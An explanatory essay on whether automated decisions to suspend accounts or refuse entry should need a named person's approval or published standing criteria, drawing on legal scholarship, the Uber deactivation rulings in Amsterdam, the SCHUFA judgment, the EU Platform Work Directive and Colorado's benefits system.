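# Human approval or published rules for automated decisions that restrict accounts or entry

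## What is decided, and two ways to authorise it

Automated restriction means using software to suspend, limit or close people's accounts, or to refuse them access to a service or entry to a country. Marketplaces, payment companies and social networks do this to their users, and visa and border authorities use related systems to select travellers for refusal or closer checks. A mistaken restriction can deprive someone of income or stop them from travelling, so it matters what authorises it.

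One way to authorise a restriction is named sign-off, in which an identifiable person with authority to refuse approves that particular restriction. The other is standing criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that apply to everyone who meets them. These criteria count as published when the people affected can read them. Sign-off determines who decides and criteria determine the standard for deciding, though debates often treat the two as rivals.

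### The stages of a restriction

Suppose an online marketplace wants to remove sellers who take money and send nothing. Someone at the company writes a criterion: suspend any seller who leaves more than five in a hundred orders undelivered. A program compares each seller's record with that limit. When a seller exceeds it, the suspension takes effect and the seller's listings disappear. The company then sends a notice, which may contain only the words "your account is suspended" or may include a statement of reasons that gives the decision, the facts and the rule applied. If the seller complains, an employee may review the case. A visa refusal can follow the same steps, with a risk profile in place of the delivery limit and an appeal or a new application at the end.

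Real systems often have more steps than this, some of them out of sight. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined European limits on solely automated decisions (those in which no person takes a meaningful part) in processes that mix manual and automated stages. They found that it is hard to say where in such a process "the decision" lies, and that an early automated step can close off outcomes even though a person acts later.

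*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a "visa streaming" tool that the British Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officers did make the final decisions, but the reply described the overall process poorly because applicants with higher risk ratings received more scrutiny. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on this defence. The full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

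### Where a person can stand

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that people take part in every automated system by designing it, choosing its data, acting on its results and evaluating it afterwards. Saying that a restriction has "a human in the loop" therefore tells the affected person very little. The human might have written the delivery limit, or might approve each suspension before it takes effect, review a suspension after a complaint, or audit a month's suspensions in bulk. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) separates a "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker who oversees individual decisions, from a "strategic decision-maker" who sets values and long-term policy.

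*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Not all writers follow these definitions. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop. An employee who has one hour to cancel an automatic suspension is therefore in the loop by their definition, but on the loop according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026).

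Baum and Laux distinguish required approval from a power of veto by whether the process can produce its result without the person. A required approval, such as named sign-off, is a gate, because nothing happens until someone approves. A veto is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can divert it. If the reviewer is ill or has two thousand cases waiting, a flagged seller goes on trading under required approval, whereas under a veto the account closes when the hour runs out. An established scale of automation levels places the two side by side, as if they differed only slightly in how automatic they are, and Baum and Laux argue that this hides a difference in kind.

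They also count people who never see the case at hand as being on the loop. Some periodically review a system's operations and adjust its future behaviour. Others set limits before it runs and revise them from experience. Neither group can stop a restriction already in progress. An appeals reviewer fits the scheme awkwardly because she reverses a single restriction after it has done some harm.

Even a gate can involve the person to different degrees. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of involvement using an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program may consult an outside source called an oracle, here the human. At the first level, the program reaches its result unaided and the human only watches. At the second, the program consults the human once, at the end, and the answer becomes the result. At the third, the program and the human interact throughout.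 An employee who receives a finished case file and two buttons is working at the second level. One who can ask for the delivery records, question the seller and send the case back is closer to the third.

Laws that call for human involvement also differ on when it must happen. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents and finds that 20 restrict or prohibit solely automated decisions. Some of those, including Brazil's and Québec's, let a machine decide alone but require protections for the person affected, such as a right to ask for human review. A restriction on an account or entry stays in force while the person waits for that review, unless another rule suspends it.

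None of these positions guarantees that the person does any work. Crootof and colleagues include ineffective humans in their definition because regulators often put people into a process without equipping them for it. Baum and Laux similarly argue that an employee who clicks "approve" on everything is necessary to the process but oversees nothing. This is rubber-stamping, the approval of a system's output without examining the case. Its opposite, meaningful human involvement, requires a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Experiments have tested how often reviewers achieve this in practice.

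### Four combinations

Since sign-off and criteria answer different questions, a company can adopt both, either or neither. The marketplace could run its suspensions in any of these ways:

| | Sellers can read the criteria | Sellers cannot read the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **A named employee approves each suspension** | The help pages state the limit of five undelivered orders in a hundred. An employee checks the record of each seller who exceeds it, then signs. | An employee reads the complaints about a seller and signs if she thinks the seller dishonest. |
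| **Software suspends without approval** | The help pages state the same limit. The program suspends any seller who passes it. | The program suspends any seller whose risk score is too high. The company discloses neither the inputs nor the cut-off. |

If the program suspends a seller under the published limit, she can see the suspension coming and dispute the count, though nobody at the company may have looked at her case. If an employee suspends her on private judgement, she has someone to ask but no published rule to check the answer against. A seller suspended under the secret score has neither a published rule to check nor anyone to ask.

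One process can also fall into different categories at different stages. In the visa streaming case, software sorted applicants under undisclosed criteria, and an officer then decided. A rule that required only a human decision at the end would not have covered the sorting. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed Binns and Veale's article for the online legal journal Jotwell in 2022, warned that such presorting may deprive people of the human judgement the law intends for them, because the person who makes the final decision tends to defer to the machine.

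### Rules and discretion

Standing criteria are rules, while sign-off usually involves some discretion, meaning the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes on the facts of a case. *Discretion and Rules* (Schneider, 1992) describes the ideal type of a rule as a binding, specific and precise direction to a judge on how to decide.

The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed". If its purpose is to spare diners disturbance, the sign is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it does not mention bears or pigs. Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a generalisation is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even where it fits its purpose badly. A doorkeeper who admits the guide dog because it will trouble nobody is treating the sign as advice, which Schauer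 calls particularistic decision-making. He also allows for a middle course, in which the doorkeeper looks for the best result in each case but gives weight to the value of having a firm rule.

Over-inclusion is easy to confuse with a false positive, which is an error where the system flags someone who does not meet the criteria. If the doorkeeper mistakes a large cat for a dog, that is a false positive, and better eyesight would prevent it. The guide dog is a dog, so better accuracy will not get it through the door; someone must rewrite the sign or make an exception. Among the marketplace's sellers, one whose parcels arrived but whose courier failed to scan them is a false positive. Another whose warehouse burned down did miss the deliveries, so the system correctly flags her under the rule.

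If a named approver may only check the facts, she can spare the seller with the unscanned parcels but must suspend the one with the burned warehouse. If she may also refuse a suspension on wider grounds, she can spare both, but the published limit becomes a less reliable guide to what will happen. An organisation that promises "human approval under published rules" has not yet specified which of these powers the approver has.

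Exceptions can also either narrow a rule or extend it. Schauer notes that letting the guide dog in seems to involve less assertion of authority than extending the sign to bears and pigs, though he adds that this depends on how one weighs wrongful use of official power against wrongful failure to use it. The difference is considerable for restrictions, because an employee who spares a seller covered by the published rules does her a favour, while one who suspends a seller the rules don't cover takes away the protection that publishing them gave her.

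Schneider doubts that either pure form is common. He says the usual choice is between different mixtures, because important legal decisions rarely exclude all discretion or leave it wholly unchecked. Automatic suspension under a published limit is also a mixture, because people chose a limit of five in a hundred rather than ten and decided what counts as undelivered.

### Rules and scores

So far, the marketplace has used a criterion that a seller can read and apply to herself. Many systems instead use a score that a program has learned from past cases. The company gives the program records of earlier sellers, both honest and fraudulent, and the program works out which combinations of features went with fraud. It might weigh the age of the account, the hours at which the seller logs in, and hundreds of other details. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that an algorithm can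 take account of many factors and weights, whereas traditional legal rules tend to be more over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A score might therefore spare the seller with the burned warehouse if similar sellers had turned out to be honest.

Rules that rely on a model's score are harder for sellers to understand. The marketplace could publish the list of features and announce that it suspends anyone who scores above 80. A seller would then technically know the rule, but she could not tell from it whether she was at risk or what to change, because it does not describe how the score is calculated. Publishing the whole model would help an expert who wanted to test it, but would hardly help the seller.

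*A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that machine-learned systems are probabilistic and give inconsistent results over time. That is too broad, since a trained model left unchanged can return the same score for the same record each time. But retraining can change the score even when the published rules stay the same. The framework recommends that government systems whose decisions affect a person be based on rules, or at least that their outputs be tested against rules for legal validity. Agencies could then still use the score to find cases, but would need a readable rule to justify the outcome.

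An approver who sees only a score of 87 can confirm only that it exceeds the threshold of 80. To judge whether the decision is justified, she also needs the underlying facts and a standard for assessing them that does not come from the score.

### What accountability requires

Both arrangements are meant to provide accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This sense is narrower than the common one, which often means little more than good conduct, and it can be checked. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and a bad judgement can have consequences for the actor. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

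Scholars have disagreed over whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, because without it the actor merely provides information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but can still secure redress.

Under this definition, publishing criteria is not enough for accountability. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite because a forum needs information, but a public web page doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about a particular case. A name at the foot of a notice identifies a possible actor, but it doesn't make the employee accountable if she never has to justify the suspension to anyone who can overturn it or discipline her.

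When a program suspends a seller without a named person's approval, the company can still be accountable, provided that a court or regulator can demand its reasons and impose consequences. Bovens wrote about European public authorities, which answer to parliaments and auditors as well as courts. A private marketplace answers to fewer such bodies, and a seller's access to them may depend on her contract and on the law of the country where she trades.

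## The case for a named person's approval in every case

Supporters want a named person to approve every restriction, and their first argument is that people who write rules cannot foresee every case. Whoever set the marketplace's delivery limit was thinking about fraud, and probably not about warehouse fires. A program that counts undelivered orders cannot distinguish the seller whose warehouse burned down from a fraudulent one unless its designers thought of fires, but a person who opens that seller's file can notice the difference.

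A person can also hear an explanation from the seller, who may know things that the company's records leave out, such as the date of the fire or the name of the insurer. Current language models can read such an explanation too, but a court cannot put a model under oath, and an employer cannot discipline it. For accountability, it matters more that an approver can refuse to sign, and that others can later ask her why she signed.

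Recital 8 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on platform work states that people who work through apps often do not know the reasons for automated decisions about them. It adds that they often cannot discuss a decision with a human contact, contest it or have it corrected.

Mistakes also seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey may overstate the share of errors if it missed workers who stayed banned and moved on to other jobs. It also doesn't show whether an approver would have prevented the errors, and people often accept what a system recommends.

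### The argument from dignity

One argument for human approval holds even if the software makes no mistakes. Losing an account can mean losing a living, and on this view people owe one another some attention before they impose such a loss. A company that lets a program close a driver's account treats him only as data, even if the program's decision is correct.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) that none of the four grounds he considers justifies a general right to a human decision. These grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state act on reasons specific to the person, and harm to third parties. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people can enforce in court would usually better address concerns about due process, privacy and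 discrimination.

Huq's alternative deals well with accuracy, because a court can test a tool on thousands of past cases. It offers less to the seller with the burned warehouse, because a tool that performs well overall can still be wrong about her, and she wants someone to look at her case. His criticism is more damaging to the idea that human involvement is respectful in itself. An employee who signs a file after twenty seconds has not given the driver a hearing or a reason. If the driver instead gets an automated notice that sets out the facts and the rule, he at least has something to answer. Concern for dignity therefore supports a right to a hearing and to reasons more clearly than it supports requiring an employee's signature.

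### Article 22 and the drivers' cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has a limited version of the right that Huq criticises. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), explains that Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome.

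Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid its prohibition by involving a person. It does not require a person to approve every restriction. Metikoš explains that European guidelines treat a decision as fully automated unless the human intervention is meaningful, so a symbolic step is not enough to avoid the prohibition.

Four drivers tested this standard against Uber in the Amsterdam courts. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity and that two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said that its internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output before they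 confirmed fraud. As described, this process was stricter than approval by one person.

The court of first instance accepted it in March 2021. The argument there was mostly about whether the decisions were "solely" automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Deactivation needed a unanimous decision by the two employees, which the judge regarded as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*.

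On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati report that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their view. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a trade press article that relies heavily on the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

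The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make actual human intervention plausible. A unanimous decision by two employees had not been enough in the other three cases. There, the court found that Uber had failed to show what its risk team had contributed, not that the team had ignored the files. A company that kept better records of the same work might have won.

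Uber disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson told the press that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the cases concerned a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day.

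The appeal court also held that Uber could not withhold all information about an automated decision from drivers on the grounds it had argued, that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. According to Metikoš, companies must disclose the factors behind the decision and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons.

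But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, and Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, having a real human decision-maker can leave the affected person with less information about the software. The interviewed driver, whose case fell outside Article 22, also lost his claim for information.

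The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A loan applicant whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA for details of the score. The agency disclosed the score but not how it had weighted the data, and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The British Home Office had defended its visa streaming tool in much the same way.

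The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency that produced the score would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. An organisation therefore cannot rely on a person's final signature if an earlier score has effectively decided the case. The Court did not specify how much reliance is enough. In this case, an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. A score that reviewers overrode in a third of cases would be harder to classify.

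A case is simpler when no human intervened. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

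Uber contests this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said company policy included human reviews. According to the Board's notice, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, so no court has given a final ruling.

The case also shows how slow this kind of accountability can be. It began in 2020, when CNIL received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. A driver whose account the software closed that year would have waited six years for the regulator's decision, and a fine does not in itself restore his account or lost income.

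### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets the strictest legal requirement for human approval. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person performing platform work "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to decisions to end the person's contract and to any other decision that is equally detrimental to them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this provision has no exception for contracts or consent. It also has no exception for short or urgent suspensions, so a platform that wants to block a driver after receiving a report of assault at 3 a.m. needs someone on duty to decide.

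Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons for a restriction by the day it takes effect, and to provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

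These duties cover decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it makes. For platform workers, this removes the problem Metikoš found in the Dutch rulings, because they no longer lose their right to an explanation when a human makes the decision.

The deadlines for correction and review can conflict. The platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, but it has two weeks from receiving a review request to answer it. A driver who requests a review ten days after the decision could receive a reply on the twenty-fourth day, ten days after the correction deadline. National legislators will have to decide how the two deadlines fit together.

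The directive requires both human decisions and disclosed criteria. Under Article 9, platforms must disclose their grounds for restricting, suspending or terminating accounts, the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each parameter. A driver should then know the standard and have a person apply it, as in the marketplace example where sellers can read the limit and an employee checks each case. Platforms must give this information to workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities, but they do not have to publish it.

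It covers only platforms that organise work, and it excludes services through which non-professionals resell goods. It would probably not help the marketplace seller, because the marketplace carries her listings but does not organise her work. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as business users under a European regulation on online intermediation services. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so a self-employed driver in that group would have a right to a human decision but would need to find a right to reasons and review in other law.

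Some decisions can hurt a driver as much as a suspension while leaving the account open. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim in the Netherlands, a drivers' foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human intervention. A driver who keeps his account but is sent almost no rides may be able to argue that this is a decision of "equivalent detriment" under the directive. The directive does not define that phrase, and it does not easily fit a long series of small allocation decisions.

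A directive requires member states to pass laws, and until they do, workers normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most governments missed it. Human Rights Watch reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by late November, while eight states, including Germany, had not published even a draft. The Hungarian news site 444, citing a survey by the Brussels outlet EUobserver, reported that Lithuania had also met the deadline. It also reported that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had fulfilled parts of the directive. The European Commission can take late governments to court, where they risk fines, but drivers in most member states still have to rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

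Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may also be waiting in the hope that the Union will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. Human Rights Watch says the Commission should refuse and start infringement proceedings promptly.

### A right to a person afterwards

British law has moved in the opposite direction. After the Amsterdam appeal, James Farrar, director of Worker Info Exchange, which had supported the drivers, warned in TaxiPoint that the British government planned to remove the protections the drivers had just used. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a change of this kind by replacing Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. The Act allows most significant decisions to be solely automated, subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

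The safeguards are the rights to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A person therefore reviews the decision after it is made instead of approving it beforehand. For example, a platform may suspend a driver at once, and an employee looks at the case if the driver objects.

A reviewer who acts on a complaint already has the driver's account, which an approver working from a file may lack, and she can spend her time on disputed cases. Yet the driver earns nothing while he waits, and people who do not understand the notice, or who expect to lose, may never complain. Under Article 10(5), a person must also decide the cases of those who do not complain.

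In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 to let a company rely on the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. A marketplace could then argue more easily that automatic suspension was necessary to its contracts with sellers. Article 10(5) is a separate rule, so this change would not by itself remove it.

### What it takes to make a decision

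Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 400 couriers. An employee receives a list of their names and scores, selects them all and clicks "suspend". This is rubber-stamping, but it is less clear whether it is also illegal.

The European Union's directive leaves open whether a human being has "taken" those 400 decisions. It distinguishes systems that take decisions from systems that support them, and that distinction would mean little if a single click could turn the first kind into the second. The European guidelines on Article 22 and the Amsterdam appeal ruling also count against treating the employee's approvals as human decisions, because she has examined nothing and spoken to nobody. But they interpret the GDPR, and a court would have to choose to apply the same standard to Article 10(5) of the directive.

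The directive requires people who oversee and evaluate automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that work. Contact persons must also have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 10(5) sets no such conditions for the person who takes the decision, so a platform could argue that its trained overseers satisfy the law even if a junior employee with a list of scores signs the suspensions.

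The directive also does not guarantee a hearing before the restriction. The worker may discuss the decision with the contact person and ask for a review, but only after the platform has made it. In the Amsterdam case, a prior interview persuaded the court that a person had really intervened. National laws could likewise require platforms to ask for the worker's side first, while allowing a short block when there is a danger to passengers.

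The worker also has no right to learn who decided. The platform must provide a contact person, but this may be someone else, and the written reasons need not carry a name. This falls short of the named sign-off that supporters describe, because the worker cannot direct questions to the person who decided. There is a reasonable case for leaving the name off the notice, since naming junior employees would expose them to the anger of people who have just lost their income. The platform could record the name internally instead. Article 21 requires that courts be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, so a judge could find out who signed and what information that person had, if the platform kept the record.

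A workable definition would start from that record. For each restriction, the approver could note what she examined besides the score, what the courier said in reply and why she agreed. If reading and recording each of the 400 cases took fifteen minutes, the work would take a hundred hours, or more than twelve eight-hour days for one person. Two people working eight hours each would have less than two and a half minutes per courier.

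## The case for published standing criteria

Careful human approval is slow and can be inconsistent. An employee who spends a hundred hours on 400 couriers' files may be stricter on Friday than on Monday, and a colleague might draw the line elsewhere. If the platform publishes the rules for when a courier loses his account, all 400 face the same test and can read it beforehand. Supporters of published criteria worry more about people deciding each case as they see fit than about rules that sometimes suit a case badly, and they do not regard such rules as an inferior substitute for judgement.

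Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, illustrated this worry in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a fable about a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For a time Rex decides each dispute as it comes, and his subjects can find no pattern in the results. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot look up. Fuller concluded that a legal system needs general rules, which its makers must publish and its officials must follow. His five other requirements include clarity and a ban on rules that nobody can obey.

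Few people read a marketplace's terms, but Fuller thought publishing rules was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read them. Others copy those who know the rules, and critics can compare the rules with what officials do. A sellers' association that knows the limit is five undelivered orders in a hundred can collect its members' suspension notices and show that the marketplace suspended some members at three.

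In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued that agencies should give up discretion they did not need and confine the rest with rules, which they could refine as they gained experience. An agency that was not ready to state a general rule could publish its answer to an imaginary case. The marketplace could announce, for example, that it will not suspend a seller whose warehouse burns down if she refunds her customers within two weeks. Every seller in that position could then claim the same treatment, which had previously depended on one employee's leniency.

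Rules also make it harder to favour a friend or punish a critic. An employee who decides case by case can overlook a friend's undelivered orders, but under a published limit she would have to falsify the count, which someone else can check. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that programmers' mistakes would more probably help some people and hurt others, whereas an official with discriminatory motives would consistently harm one group. Her comparison concerns accidental errors, but even a correctly programmed limit on undelivered orders may fall hardest on sellers in places with unreliable couriers. Publishing the limit does not fix this, although it lets those sellers see the cause and argue for a different limit.

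### Gaming a published limit

Dishonest people can also use a published threshold to work out how much they can cheat without exceeding it. If the limit is five undelivered orders in a hundred, a fraudulent seller could deliver ninety-five cheap stickers, keep the money for five expensive phones, and stay within the limit.

The flaw in this example is what the marketplace counts. If it measured the value of undelivered goods, sellers could no longer hide undelivered phones among sticker orders, and the marketplace could still publish the new limit. Keeping the limit secret would not have fixed the flaw. A fraudster with several accounts could also find a secret limit by experiment, while an honest seller would risk losing their only account by trying. Some platforms already accept the risk of publishing limits. Meta, for instance, has published how many strikes, or recorded violations, lead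 to each restriction on Facebook.

The objection is stronger against publishing detection methods. A marketplace can announce that it suspends sellers who forge delivery records without explaining how it spots a forgery. Uber's argument that disclosure would help people evade its fraud checks failed in Amsterdam to justify withholding everything, but it might justify withholding some details. Citron wants governments to publish the source code of their decision systems, but she accepts that public safety might outweigh transparency for the American "No Fly" list, which bars people from flights. Such secrecy can harm people the system wrongly flags. If the marketplace keeps its method secret, it should at least tell the seller which record it thinks she forged, so that she can produce the original.

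### Rules for classes and hearings for individuals

American constitutional law has long distinguished between making a rule and applying it to one person. Citron illustrates the distinction with two Supreme Court cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners a special tax that depended on facts specific to each of them, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), a state board had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and the Court held that an owner had no such right, because it is "impracticable that every one should have a direct voice" in adopting a rule that applies to more than a few people.

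If the marketplace were a public body, setting the threshold at five undelivered orders rather than ten would resemble the decision in *Bi-Metallic*. Whether a particular seller's parcels arrived would resemble the question in *Londoner*, and she would have a strong claim to a hearing on it. A published rule therefore reduces what a hearing has to cover but doesn't remove the need for one.

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) applied a similar idea to disability benefits. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, had applied for benefits that depended partly on whether she could do other work. The government had begun answering that question with a published table instead of afresh in every case. The table combined a person's physical capacity, age, education and work experience to indicate whether enough suitable jobs existed in the national economy. The Supreme Court upheld the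 table because the number of such jobs did not vary from one applicant to the next. Campbell could still bring evidence about her own abilities and argue that the table did not fit her case.

This model fits private platforms less well because nobody elects the people who write their rules. In *Bi-Metallic*, the Court could refuse individual hearings partly because citizens have political power over those who tax them. American agencies must also publish drafts of many rules and invite comments before adopting them. A marketplace can change its limit overnight. Publishing the new limit notifies sellers but gives them no say in it, and a seller who dislikes it can complain or leave.

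### The German test for full automation

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion where a statute provides that it "may" close a business, because someone must choose whether to do so. It has a margin of judgement where the courts largely defer to its assessment of an open-ended legal term, as they do with some examination marks.

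If a statute required an authority to withdraw a trader's licence after three unpaid fees, and a legal provision allowed automation, a program could withdraw the licence on its own. Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that automates to consider facts the person supplies that matter to the case and that the automated process would miss. If that rule covered the marketplace, it would help the seller whose courier forgot to scan her parcels, but not the seller with the burned warehouse, unless the criteria made the fire relevant.

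Citron reached a similar position from American law nine years earlier. She prefers well-implemented automation where consistency matters more than discretion, but would not automate a policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances software cannot anticipate. She also treats the phrase "decision maker may" as a sign that automation is inappropriate.

Both tests depend on the rule that legislators or agencies have chosen, and the wish to automate can influence that choice. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A legislature can likewise satisfy section 35a by replacing "may" with "must". The decision then becomes suitable for automation because the legislature has removed the power to make exceptions, whether or not people needed them.

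### When the program departs from the rule

A published rule protects people only if the program applies it. Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which assessed claims for public benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it.

One of these rules denied patients with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another stopped food assistance for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system also wrongly gave food assistance to students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. It produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, and caseworkers sometimes entered fictitious data to get around the faults.

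The episode weakens the claim that automated rules always follow the law they implement, but it supports the argument that an error in a rule can be easier to find and repair than an error in someone's judgement. Citron could compare the program with the published law and see that it was plainly wrong. She found many of the errors in the state's own release notes, which recorded the corrections, and each correction applied to every later applicant. Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, but their review did not keep the errors out.

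However, programmers left some incorrect rules in place for long periods despite heavy pressure to fix them, and changing a rule does not by itself compensate someone who went without treatment. Citron therefore wants each system to keep an audit trail that records the facts and the actual rules behind every step of a decision, and the names of the people who entered the facts. The Colorado system kept no audit trail. With one, a cancer patient's lawyer could have seen that the program had applied an asset limit and asked which law contained it.

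A form can depart from the law just as a calculation can. In 2005 Florida's online application for benefits made people choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the website was the only way to do so, and caseworkers could not override it. Comparing refusals with the published eligibility criteria would not have revealed the problem, because these relatives could not apply and so were never refused.

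Learned scores are harder to reconcile with published criteria. Citron wrote that automated systems inherently apply rules, because software fixes in advance the outcome for any set of facts. A fixed model that scores sellers from hundreds of details fits that description, but even if the company publishes every number in it, the model resembles Rex's secret code because no seller could use the numbers to guide her conduct. A company that takes published criteria seriously must therefore keep such a score out of the final decision and use it, at most, to choose which records to check against a readable rule. The EU Court of Justice's 2022 ruling on air passenger data likewise requires criteria set in advance and excludes self-learning systems that could change them without human intervention. Keeping the score out of the final decision can reduce accuracy, because a readable rule may miss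 a fraud that the score would have caught.

### Publish, follow and allow exceptions

English law offers a way to handle cases that nobody foresaw when a rule was written. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company had bought large numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each and applied for government grants for them. The Board had discretion over these grants and had adopted a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided that it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the Board had listened to its case.

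This condition is hard for automated decisions to meet. A program that compares a price with £25 cannot recognise a new argument, so an authority that automates such a policy needs a way for applicants to reach a person who is allowed to make exceptions. *British Oxygen* does not require that person to approve every refusal. She can deal with the applicants who say their case is different, while the program applies the rule to everyone else.

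English courts also expect an authority to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Knights (2011), in *Case Comment*, reads *Kambadzi* as confirming this duty. In that case, the Home Office had not carried out the regular reviews that its own policy required for people in immigration detention.

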